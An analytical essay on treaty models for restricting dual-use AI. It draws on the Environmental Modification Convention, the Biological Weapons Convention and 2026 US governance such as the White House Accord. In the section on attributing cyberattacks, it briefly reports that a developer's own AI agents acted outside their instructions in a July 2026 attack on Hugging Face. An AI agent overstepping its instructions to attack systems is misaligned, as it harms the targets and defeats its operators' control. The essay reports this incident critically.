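# Treaty models for restricting dual-use AI: scope, verification and expert fact-finding

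## Dual-use technology, diffuse harm and the parts of a treaty

A dual-use technology has both legitimate civilian uses and military or harmful ones. Chlorine purifies drinking water and has also been used as a weapon. A laboratory that grows a pathogen to make a vaccine already has much of what a weapons programme would need. Since the mid-twentieth century, states have concluded several agreements meant to restrict the harmful uses of such technologies while still allowing the civilian ones.

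Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, examined five of these arrangements for lessons about artificial intelligence:

- the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear programmes into weapons programmes
- the START treaties, which cut American and Russian nuclear arsenals
- the Chemical Weapons Convention and the organisation that verifies it
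- the Biological Weapons Convention
- the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods

The selection is a little loose, since the START treaties limited finished nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, which have hardly any civilian use. It also leaves out the environmental treaties, where a different difficulty is greatest.

That difficulty is diffuse harm, meaning damage spread over many victims, a wide area or a long time, so that it is hard to establish what caused it and who is responsible. For example, if a state seeds clouds with silver iodide, an ordinary technique for encouraging rain, and a flood follows across the border, three questions arise, each needing its own evidence.

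- Did harm occur? River gauges, photographs and death records settle this quickly.
- Was a banned act the cause? The storm might have dropped the same rain unseeded. Nobody has a second copy of that week's weather without the seeding in it, so a meteorologist can offer a probability at best. If the treaty bans only hostile seeding, the purpose of the flights matters too.
- Who did it? A third country may have seeded the same clouds, or a private contractor may have flown without telling any government.

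Attribution usually means establishing who caused a harmful event, as distinct from establishing that it happened. Treaty drafters can reduce their dependence on it by banning possession of an object instead of banning a harmful effect. A ban on an effect applies only after the damage, when somebody must prove who caused it. If possession is banned, an inspector can find the object in a warehouse before anyone is hurt, and the warehouse's owner is usually known.

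### The working parts

Treaties that restrict a technology draw on a common stock of parts, though few contain them all.

- Scope starts from the parties' bargain over which acts, objects, purposes or effects to cover, and yields a test for telling permitted activity from banned activity.
- Declarations turn each state's own records of its facilities, materials and activities into a formal baseline that other parties can check.
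- Monitoring gathers satellite images, sensor readings or trade data over time and produces signs that a declaration may be wrong or incomplete.
- Inspection requires access to a particular place, and its product is a first-hand account of what was there on that date.
- Fact-finding begins with an allegation, adds samples, documents and testimony, and ends in a finding about what happened and sometimes about who did it.
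- Response takes a finding, or a suspicion that nobody has managed to clear up, and attaches a consequence to it, from consultations to sanctions.
- Amendment feeds new technology and past experience back into the treaty, as a revised text, list or threshold.

Iran's nuclear programme, as Wasil and colleagues recount it, went through most of this sequence. Iran pursued secret nuclear work from the late 1990s. An opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed it in 2002, after declarations and monitoring had failed to reveal it. IAEA inspectors then visited Iran and found that it had violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency has no power to punish violations, so it reported the matter to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspection in exchange for sanctions relief.

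The United States left that deal in 2018. Its objections were partly about verification, but also about Iran's missiles and role in regional conflicts, which the deal did not cover. IAEA reports showed that Iran kept complying at first, then complied less as American sanctions tightened. The inspectors had done their job, but the response failed over matters that were mostly outside their authority.

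One part of a treaty can also fail while the others hold. Russia halted on-site inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads and delivery systems, so its scope survived, but each lost much of its ability to verify the other's compliance. The weak point of the Wassenaar Arrangement is amendment. Members update its control lists by consensus, and Russia has been accused of blocking updates. A list that nobody can revise covers less of the technology every year, which is a problem in a field that changes as fast as AI.

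### Frontier AI and training compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by processing enormous amounts of text and other data on specialised chips. Once trained, the same model can write software, summarise medical research or plan a chemistry experiment.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is that training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single chip that sustained 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 380 years to perform them, and 10,000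 such chips would take about two weeks. Training compute appeals to people who design rules because developers can calculate it in advance and because it depends on large numbers of physical chips.

Training compute is a proxy for danger, and it may not remain a good one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules tied to a model's characteristics, including training compute, may soon go out of date. Developers now combine several models with other software, and the capabilities of the combined system depend on that software and the computing power used to run it, as well as on the original training. The paper also objects to rules aimed at uses, because the compliance costs fall on everyone who adopts the technology. It proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful systems. The argument concerns domestic law,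 but treaty drafters must also choose whether to target models, uses or companies.

Frontier AI is dual-use to an unusual degree. The chips that train a model for drug discovery can also train one for breaking into computer networks, and often a single model can do both. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, that it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, argued that such models are both weapons and the next big thing in commercial software. He acknowledged that some people doubted Anthropic's account of the danger. Still, companies including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined a project to repair the security flaws that Mythos had found. Both fixing a flaw and exploiting it start with finding it. A test can measure how well a model finds flaws, but the score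 is the same whether a hospital's security staff or an intruder uses the model.

Inspectors can weigh nuclear material to check whether any is missing, but the theft of an AI model may leave no gap in an inventory because copying its weights leaves the original intact. The copy can run on any sufficiently large set of chips, where the developer cannot see how it is used. Investigators cannot reliably tell from a piece of malicious code which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs of what users do with it, but those logs do not cover copies run elsewhere.

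A cyberattack can closely resemble the flood. If malicious software shuts down a hospital network, the harm is plain within minutes, but investigators may struggle to say whether a frontier model played any part. They may also struggle to say whether the author was a state, a criminal group or a developer's own AI agents (systems that take actions through software tools) acting outside their instructions. AI agents did this in the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

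A workable scope is still possible. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to American export controls, which for decades have set public thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption or the performance of computing hardware. These let companies work out their obligations while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She suggests an equivalent for AI, with published capability or computing thresholds that trigger a review. However, hacking ability has no obvious numerical measure comparable to the bit length of encryption.

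### International rules in late 2026

Researchers have published drafts of a treaty on frontier AI, but at the end of 2026 no treaty in force limited the capabilities of the models that states or companies may build. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defence.

Governments have mostly produced declarations. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, 28 signatories, including the United States and China, acknowledged that many risks from AI are international and called for cooperation. The declaration of the 2026 New Delhi summit instead emphasized "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy that enables innovation, according to MeriTalk, which notes that this fits well with the Trump administration's position. President Trump has said the United States opposes "any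 form of globalist regulation" of AI.

In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), they pledged to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power and networks that AI supply chains rely on. The declaration is closer to the Wassenaar Arrangement than to an arms treaty because it deals with who obtains the technology, and the reported text sets no limit on what the signatories themselves build. China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings in the field.

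Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed at their November meeting that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this point. Without a text, no one can check the scope of the commitment. In September the two governments also discussed a channel for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating in mid-November.

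Binding rules exist at regional and national level, but they have gaps. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risks to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report incidents. Huijts notes in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the Act generally excludes internal research models and pre-market testing, so it may not cover an accident in a developer's own test environment. In the United States, the federal approach relies largely on voluntary safeguards while several bills are pending in Congress, according to Tam in *United States*. Some states have gone further. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

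Although the US approach is voluntary, the government has still intervened. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. De Mooy reports that the White House decided to keep the framework secret, and that over the same period an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. A government that can do this to its own companies could presumably enforce a treaty's limits at home, but other states could not judge from a secret framework whether it was doing so.

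### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects an order issued the same day. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. All six companies are American, and no other government signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

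The accord sets out four layers of control for each company:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and says that models must not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
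3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and sees to it that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* says it lacks penalties, a federal agency to supervise compliance, qualifications for the auditors, methods for their tests, and any duty to publish the results. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form or had promised them.

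A former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States goes further in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The committee's agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord says that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and the former official regards both words as unfalsifiable. That is a fair criticism of those words, but the accord also contains a loosely worded promise that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

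Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* discusses the suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, could enforce that promise by punishing companies that break a public commitment. Perhaps it could, but the commission would first have to learn of the breach, and the companies may keep their audit reports private.

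The accord has some of the parts of a treaty: a rough scope, monitoring by the companies themselves, and an external audit that resembles inspection. It does not require declarations to an outside body and has no procedure for disputed incidents. If there is a bad finding, the company's own board alone decides how to respond.

The administration has since set dates for some of these commitments. Its AI task force met the signatories on 3 December 2026, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the timetable from the White House statement. By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 each company is to set its own internal minimum standards for those controls, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review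 compliance.

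## A ban on effects in the Environmental Modification Convention

The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 (ENMOD) forbids states to use the environment as a weapon against one another. It bans an effect but does not restrict equipment. A member state may own cloud-seeding aircraft, train crews and make rain regularly. It breaks the convention only if it makes rain with hostile intent and does enough damage to another member. The convention exists mainly because the United States tried to flood enemy roads by cloud seeding.

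### From cloud seeding to a treaty

The CIA began seeding clouds during the Vietnam War in 1963, and the US Air Force took part from 1967 to 1972. According to *Limiting the Misuse of the Environment during Peacetime and War* (Vöneky, 2020), the aims were to lengthen the monsoon over Vietnam and Laos, make roads impassable, flood supply lines and hamper anti-aircraft missiles. Officials in the Johnson administration disagreed about whether this was legal, and no treaty dealt with it specifically. Seymour Hersh exposed the operation in the New York Times in July 1972. It seems to have produced very little extra rain, but senators worried that a later attempt might be more effective. In July 1973 the Senate called for a treaty banning any use of environmental modification as a weapon of war, as well as research aimed at such use, but the negotiated treaty did not include the research ban.

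The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in July 1974 to discuss the matter and held three rounds of talks in 1974 and 1975, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a summary by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). In September 1974, before the talks had finished, the Soviet government gave the UN General Assembly a draft treaty that covered burning vegetation and draining or flooding rivers and lakes by any method. The draft was broader than the United States wanted. The US Defense Department hoped to keep the option of making fog or rain for tactical purposes, and it had asked that any treaty apply only to effects that were long-lasting, widespread or severe.

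In August 1975 the two governments submitted identical drafts to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body of about thirty states. The drafts contained the Defense Department's threshold and left out the burning and the flooding.

According to the committee's 1976 report to the United Nations, Mexico objected to the threshold because it was alarmed that a treaty could legitimize "monstrous techniques" if their effects were small or short enough. It also expected any judgement of those effects to involve a large subjective element, and it wanted the whole clause deleted. Brazil, which had supported the superpowers' draft from the outset, also saw risks in this article.

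The clause stayed in the convention, which the General Assembly approved on 10 December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. Mexico voted against the convention, along with Albania, Ecuador, Grenada, Kenya, Kuwait, Panama and Zambia. The convention opened for signature in May 1977 and entered into force in October 1978.

### The test in Articles I to III

The main rules are in the first three articles of the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1976). Article I contains the ban, Article II defines the techniques it covers, and Article III protects their peaceful use. Under these articles, a party breaks the ban only if four conditions are all met.

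1. Is the party making military or other hostile use of a technique? The rule applies in peacetime as well as in war.
2. Does the technique change the Earth or outer space through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes? The Earth here includes its plants and animals, ground, water and air.
3. Are the effects widespread, long-lasting or severe?
4. Are those effects the means of destruction, damage or injury to another party?

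The word "deliberate" applies to the manipulation but, on Vöneky's reading, not to the damage, so a state that seeds clouds to muddy a road and floods a town cannot use as a defence that it expected less rain. The convention does not cover environmental damage that is a by-product of fighting. During the negotiations, the US delegate gave the examples of bomb craters and vehicle exhaust.

The committee defined the three words from the third question in an "Understanding", a note it sent to the General Assembly with the draft. The United Nations Treaty Series reprints the note.

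- "Widespread" means an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres.
- "Long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season.
- "Severe" means serious or significant harm to human life, to natural and economic resources or to other assets, or a disruption of them on that scale.

The first two thresholds can be checked by measuring area and duration, but "severe" has no number attached. When Turkey signed, it complained that the terms needed clearer definitions and reserved the right to interpret them itself. It never ratified. The legal standing of the Understandings is also unclear. UNODA calls them an integral part of the convention, but says in the next sentence that they are part of the negotiating record and not incorporated in the convention. Vöneky treats them as drafting history, which lawyers may use only as a secondary aid to interpretation. She still uses the figures,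 since there is no evidence that the parties want different ones.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, also from 1977, has a rule about damage to the natural environment in war. Its wording is very similar, but the two rules work quite differently.

| | ENMOD | Additional Protocol I |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct covered | Hostile use of environmental modification techniques | Any method or means of warfare |
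| When it applies | Peace and war | International armed conflict |
| Threshold | Widespread, long-lasting **or** severe | Widespread, long-term **and** severe |
| Meaning of the time element | Months, or about a season | A decade or more, according to the drafting record |
| Incidental damage | Not covered | Covered if the attacker intended or should have expected it |

Damage can meet or fail each of the three criteria, which gives eight possible combinations. Seven of them satisfy ENMOD, which joins the criteria with "or", and only one satisfies the Protocol, which joins them with "and". Suppose an army deliberately ruins 500 square kilometres of marsh, and the marsh recovers after eight years. The damage easily passes ENMOD's threshold but fails the Protocol's, however severe it was, because it lasted less than a decade.

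ENMOD is still not the stricter treaty overall, because it covers only attacks that work by changing the environment, while the Protocol covers ordinary bombs and shells. Vöneky thinks the negotiators could accept the lower threshold set by the "or" because the ban already covered so few kinds of attack.

### What the ban leaves out

The largest exclusion is peaceful use. Under Article III, the convention shall not hinder such use, and the parties promise to exchange scientific information about it. The convention does not define "peaceful". Vöneky argues that a state cannot escape the ban just by claiming a peaceful aim, since no government would admit to a hostile one. If no peaceful explanation is plausible, she would find a breach unless the state can prove otherwise.

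With a dual-use technology, a plausible peaceful explanation is nearly always available. Farmers want rain, and governments may want to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to slow global warming, a form of geoengineering. If such a project dried out a neighbour's fields, the neighbour might have a claim under other law, but it would have no case under ENMOD without showing a hostile or military purpose.

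The convention also does not cover harm below its threshold. In 1976 the Dutch delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that he had struggled to find examples of hostile acts the convention would still allow. His examples were making or clearing fog and diverting a creek near a border. The gap is small on paper, but it is roughly the one the US Defense Department had wanted for its tactical weather-making, so Mexico had a point. The convention has no rule for adding up small operations. A state could seed clouds over one valley after another, each time affecting an area too small to meet the threshold, and another party would have to argue that the flights formed a single technique. An AI treaty with an effect threshold would need to address the same problem.

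The ban covers only damage to another state that is party to the convention, not damage to non-parties, the high seas or the acting state's own territory. Some delegations wanted to protect all states, but most thought that states would then have no reason to join. Britain and the Netherlands later declared that they would extend their obligations to non-parties that behaved as the convention requires. Kuwait, which joined after voting against the convention in 1976, limited its duties to parties that comply.

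Research and development is the most disputed exclusion. The convention does not mention developing weapons, and parties are free to develop any technique with at least one plausible peaceful purpose. Vöneky argues that the promise "not to engage" in hostile use also rules out developing a technique purely for hostile purposes. She acknowledges that other scholars hold that even a failed attempt to cause damage does not breach the convention. Her reading would make a better treaty, but it would be very hard to enforce because nobody may inspect a party's laboratories without its consent.

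### Oil fires and herbicides

In 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. The purpose was hostile, the wells burned for months, and the damage fell on Kuwait, which was by then a party to the Convention. Whether the ban covers the fires therefore depends on whether setting fire to an oil well is an environmental modification technique.

Most scholars say Iraq's oil fires and spills in the 1991 Gulf War were not environmental modification under the convention, according to Vöneky. The Iraqis destroyed man-made installations, and the smoke and oil caused harm as ordinary pollution. On this view, the convention applies only when an attacker modifies the environment and the modified environment then does the damage. A reasonable counterargument is that smoke on that scale changes the composition of the atmosphere, and Article II mentions both "composition" and "atmosphere".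 Argentina's delegation called the fires a clear-cut example of what the convention prohibits. Nobody had to settle the argument, because Iraq had signed the convention but not ratified it and so was not bound by the ban.

American forces had sprayed herbicides over large areas of Vietnamese forest. At their second review conference, held in Geneva in September 1992, the parties agreed by consensus that the hostile use of herbicides falls under the ban if it "upsets the ecological balance of a region" and so causes the necessary effects and damage to another party. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken, legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quote this agreement in their 2026 article *ENMOD* as proof that a simple technique can qualify.

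The conference took its position from the US delegate's answer to a British question in April 1976. He had said that the convention would prohibit such use of herbicides, and that upsetting a region's ecological balance would be a widespread effect at the very least. The third question in the test is therefore almost settled in a herbicide case, but a hostile purpose, an upset to the ecological balance, and damage to a party must still be shown.

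The agreement poses a problem for the scholars who exclude the oil fires. Herbicide kills plants directly, without first causing a storm or earthquake. If using it counts as deliberately manipulating natural processes, it is hard to see why burning down the same forest would not.

Canada's delegate, Mason, made a similar complaint at the closing meeting. According to the United Nations' *Compte rendu analytique provisoire de la 6ème séance* (1992), she said that some parties regarded the convention as a futuristic document about exotic technologies, yet accepted that it covered herbicides, which are low technology. Canada preferred to say that it covered every technique, whatever the level of technology, and Finland agreed. Mason also described a fundamental disagreement about the convention's purpose, since at least one party held that it merely banned a method of warfare and had nothing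 to do with protecting the environment.

### Two readings of Article II

Adam Roberts and Yoram Dinstein are the best-known defenders of a narrow reading. Roberts distinguishes damage to the environment from damage done by the forces of the environment, and thinks ENMOD concerns only the latter. Dinstein holds that the attacker must use the natural process itself as a weapon. On this reading, ENMOD would cover a tsunami that a state set off on purpose but normally not the poisoning of a lake.

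The convention gives them some support. Its preamble refers to "new means of warfare" and to scientific advances that may open new possibilities. Another Understanding lists examples of what the techniques could cause, most of which seem far-fetched, such as earthquakes, tsunamis, cyclones, and changes in ocean currents or the ozone layer. Several delegations asked for more realistic examples in 1976 but did not get them.

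Jarose argued in 2024 for a much wider reading of Article II, and Murphy and Obregón Gieseken adopt it. On this view, the article requires no particular level of technology and can cover "burning, poisoning and physical shifting" if the attacker means to change the environment. The threshold and other conditions still apply.

The main argument concerns the purpose of the list of examples. The American delegate explained during the negotiations that the list contained phenomena so destructive that causing them with hostile intent would always break the ban; it was never meant to mark the lower limit. The list is expressly incomplete, and it includes "an upset in the ecological balance of a region", which an army can cause with chainsaws. The same delegate distinguished intended from incidental environmental damage and did not mention advanced technology as a condition.

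Jarose's reading of the wording is more convincing, and the herbicide decision is difficult to explain on any other basis. But the wide reading is not settled law. The parties discussed low-technology damage in 1992 and agreed only on herbicides. At the closing meeting, the Dutch delegate took the result as recognition that the treaty covered any technique meeting the criteria of Article I, which goes further than the agreed sentence about herbicides.

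The difference matters for cases like the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine, which an explosion destroyed in June 2023, flooding a large area downstream. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the convention. If Russian forces blew up the dam in order to cause the flood, they probably violated the convention under the wide reading. Whether they violated it under the narrow reading is unclear, because a force of nature did the damage but the attacker destroyed a man-made structure.

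### A quiet record

ENMOD has 78 parties, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except France. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken count just nine new parties in the last twenty years. The Biological Weapons Convention, which served as a model for parts of ENMOD's text, had 183 parties in 2020.

No state has ever made a formal complaint under ENMOD. None has asked for the committee of experts that the convention provides for fact-finding, although several parties said in 1992 that they intended to. No review conference has met since 1992. In 2013 the UN Secretary-General asked the parties whether they wanted a third conference, and fewer than the necessary ten said yes.

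The parties once treated the absence of complaints as a sign of success. A draft resolution before the General Assembly of the United Nations (1992) noted with satisfaction the review conference's finding that they had faithfully met their obligations under Article I. That finding may be correct, but the absence of complaints is weak evidence for it, because the convention provides no routine inspections or declarations that might uncover a violation. Vöneky points out that if a state today ran a secret programme like the one in Vietnam, and nobody leaked it, the convention would offer no procedure for finding out.

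Even if there were no violations, the ban may not be the reason. If it were, we would expect at least some states outside the convention to have taken up the weapons that members gave up. But the ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or any Hostile Use*, a fact sheet from January 2003, says that the feared new means of warfare had not emerged, and does not limit this to the parties. The timing does not suggest that the ban was responsible either. The US Air Force stopped its cloud seeding in 1972, six years before the convention entered into force, and American officials had concluded in private that weather weapons had limited military value.

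The convention probably banned mostly things that no military wanted. According to Vöneky, the standard account for many years was that the superpowers agreed to it because the weapons were too unpredictable or too fanciful to be useful in war. An artificial hurricane, for example, might turn back on the side that created it. The account needs one correction, because the United States had used both herbicides and battlefield rainmaking. But the ban on these techniques was weak or came late. The threshold was meant to keep battlefield rainmaking legal, and the parties did not confirm that herbicides were covered until 1992, long after the spraying in Vietnam had ended.

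The convention may still be useful, because a ban that restricts little when states sign it could constrain them once the technology improves. Australia's 2024 guide to the legal review of new weapons includes a check against ENMOD, and Uruguay and Senegal have made violations a crime. A government lawyer could stop a project during a legal review without anyone outside hearing about it. No public example of this exists, so any effect cannot be measured.

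### The case for revival

Murphy and Obregón Gieseken argue that the convention has become more useful over time. Their first reason is that science can now do things that were only imagined in the 1970s, above all in biotechnology and geoengineering. Vöneky had made much the same point in 2020, with the example of gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population such as mosquitoes. A hostile release of such insects would be a deliberate manipulation of natural processes on almost anyone's reading. Geoengineering is a harder case because any government that tried it would say, probably sincerely, that it was fighting climate change.

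They also think that climate change gives militaries more reason to be interested in the weather, and that damaged environments now recover more slowly. At Fao in southern Iraq, people still blame their water and farming problems partly on the felling of date palms during the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s. The claim about military interest is more speculative, and they make it cautiously.

Their last reason is that monitoring has improved. The UN Environment Programme, campaign groups and volunteer researchers now regularly document environmental damage in war zones, which makes the figures in the Understandings much easier to apply than they were in 1977. Satellite images can show that 300 square kilometres of forest died and whether it was still dead a season later, but the cause and purpose of the damage remain as hard to prove as ever.

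The article urges more states to join, particularly in Africa and the Middle East, where few states are parties and the environment is under great strain. In October 2024, Nigeria and the EU member states pledged to consider joining. Most EU members had joined long before, but as of 2020, Croatia, France, Latvia and Malta had not. The convention had 78 parties in September 2020 and still had 78 when Murphy and Obregón Gieseken wrote in 2026.

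## A ban on purposes without inspection in the Biological Weapons Convention

ENMOD applies only after damage has happened, but a state violates the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) by growing or keeping germs for a weapon, even if nobody ever releases them. The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Under the convention, whether a flask of bacteria is legal depends on what its owner wants it for, but no one has the right to inspect.

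### The general purpose criterion

Under Article I, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for prophylactic (disease-preventing), protective or other peaceful purposes (quoted in Giordano 2025, *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*). The same promise covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

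The general purpose criterion bans all biological agents and toxins unless they are held for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that suit that purpose. A strain or amount that does not suit the purpose is therefore illegal, even if the purpose is permitted.

Suppose a laboratory works on anthrax and owns a 1,000-litre fermenter, a steel tank for growing bacteria. The staff and equipment are the same in every row below.

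| What the laboratory holds | Stated purpose | Result under Article I |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A weakened strain, in batches that match its vaccine orders | Making vaccine | Lawful |
| A few vials of a deadly strain | Testing the vaccine | Lawful |
| Hundreds of litres of the deadly strain | Testing the vaccine | Unlawful, because no test needs so much |
| A few vials of a strain altered to defeat the vaccine | Learning whether an enemy could do the same | Disputed |

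The fermenter itself is legal in every row because it was not designed to spread germs. An inspector who found it would learn very little without examining its contents, the order book and the freezers.

In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the Pentagon planned to make a vaccine-resistant anthrax strain like one Russian scientists had described. The CIA had also built a germ bomblet modelled on a Soviet one, and another Pentagon project had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts, though it grew only harmless bacteria. US officials called all this work defensive. The bomblet was the hardest to justify, because the convention's clause on weapons makes no explicit exception for protective purposes.

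The criterion has an advantage over ENMOD's test because an accuser need only show that the material has no peaceful justification, without proving a hostile plan. A government found with a tonne of dried anthrax could not defend itself by refusing to disclose its intentions.

The wording also covers later advances in biology because it names no specific germ or technique. Biologists first joined DNA from different organisms in the laboratory in 1972, the year the convention opened for signature. Article I still covers a virus engineered today because it applies to agents whatever their origin or method of production, as review conferences have repeatedly confirmed. Giordano credits the criterion's breadth with helping the treaty survive scientific progress. The Wassenaar control lists, by contrast, soon go out of date without revision.

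Giordano objects that this breadth turns modern disputes into arguments about interpretation, such as when a machine for high-throughput gene editing becomes weapons capacity. The convention clearly covers the finished powder but barely addresses the software, sequence data and contract laboratories that might lead to it. He proposes an annex, revised on a schedule, that would define new techniques and list signs of suspicious work by process and scale. This would help as long as governments treated the entries as examples, but if they came to read the annex as a complete list, it would bring back the problem that Article I avoids.

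### A support unit of four

The convention does not require parties to declare laboratories and creates no inspectorate. A British draft of 1969 would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use of germ weapons. But the Soviet Union opposed inspection, and the United States, which gave up its own germ weapons that November, did not insist on it. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The parties had no permanent secretariat until 2006, when they set up an Implementation Support Unit in Geneva with three staff. In 2022 they agreed to add a fourth.

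Governments exchange voluntary annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, but nobody is responsible for checking them. The parties introduced them in 1987 and expanded them in 1991. The reports cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks, national laws and past weapons work.

Many governments send no reports. Of the 189 parties, 136 have sent at least one since 2020, but only 60 have done so every year (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*). As of mid-2025, 35 had never sent one. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites the support unit's figures for 2025. Governments sent 113 reports that year and restricted access to 74, leaving 39 public reports from about a fifth of the parties.

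Smith and colleagues attribute the missing reports less to political resistance than to a shortage of staff and administrative continuity. This is plausible for a small health ministry, where one official may have to collect answers from several other departments. That explanation does not help much with a government that has something to hide, because it can fill in the forms and leave things out. The Soviet Union joined the exchange in 1987 and left the largest germ-weapons programme in history out of its reports.

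### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official copies, and it was in breach from the day the treaty entered into force. Its army had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s, after signing the convention, Soviet leaders secretly expanded the work and created Biopreparat, an organisation whose public work on medicines and vaccines hid its weapons development.

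Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-in-command, who left for the United States in 1992, said that about 60,000 people worked in the whole programme at its peak in the late 1980s. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had fermenters of 20,000 litres each. He estimated that it could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year if war came. The plant was disguised as a civilian factory making products such as pesticides, some of which come from bacteria grown in the same kind of tank. Alibek's numbers deserve some caution because they are partly one defector's recollection, but American teams visited Stepnogorsk in the 1990s and saw the fermenters.

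Former participants have said that Moscow believed the American renunciation of 1969 was a trick. The lack of inspection let the Soviet Union cheat, and also left the United States with no accepted way to show that it had stopped.

The secret nearly came out in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Anthrax occurs in livestock in that region, and some American scientists found the explanation believable for years. In 1992 and 1993, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson visited the city and interviewed the victims' families. The team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site on the day of the leak. Livestock had died along the same line up to about 50 kilometres away.

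By then Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had exposed the programme after defecting to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments pressed the Soviet government in private, and in January 1991 their experts toured four Biopreparat sites. At one site they noticed dents in the steel of a test chamber that looked like explosion marks. According to Alibek's later account, their hosts said workmen had made the dents with hammers.

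Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and banned it. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement collapsed in the mid-1990s before Russia had opened its military biological institutes. Since 2021 the US State Department has said in its compliance reports that Russia has an offensive programme. Russia denies it, and no inspector has the authority to settle the matter.

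The convention may still have done some good. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. As with ENMOD, this is hard to test, because armies have their own reasons to avoid a weapon that acts slowly and can infect their own troops. South Africa also ran a secret programme in the 1980s while it was a party to the convention. But governments that pursue these weapons now do so in secret, which suggests that they expect discovery to harm them.

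### From VEREX to the American rejection

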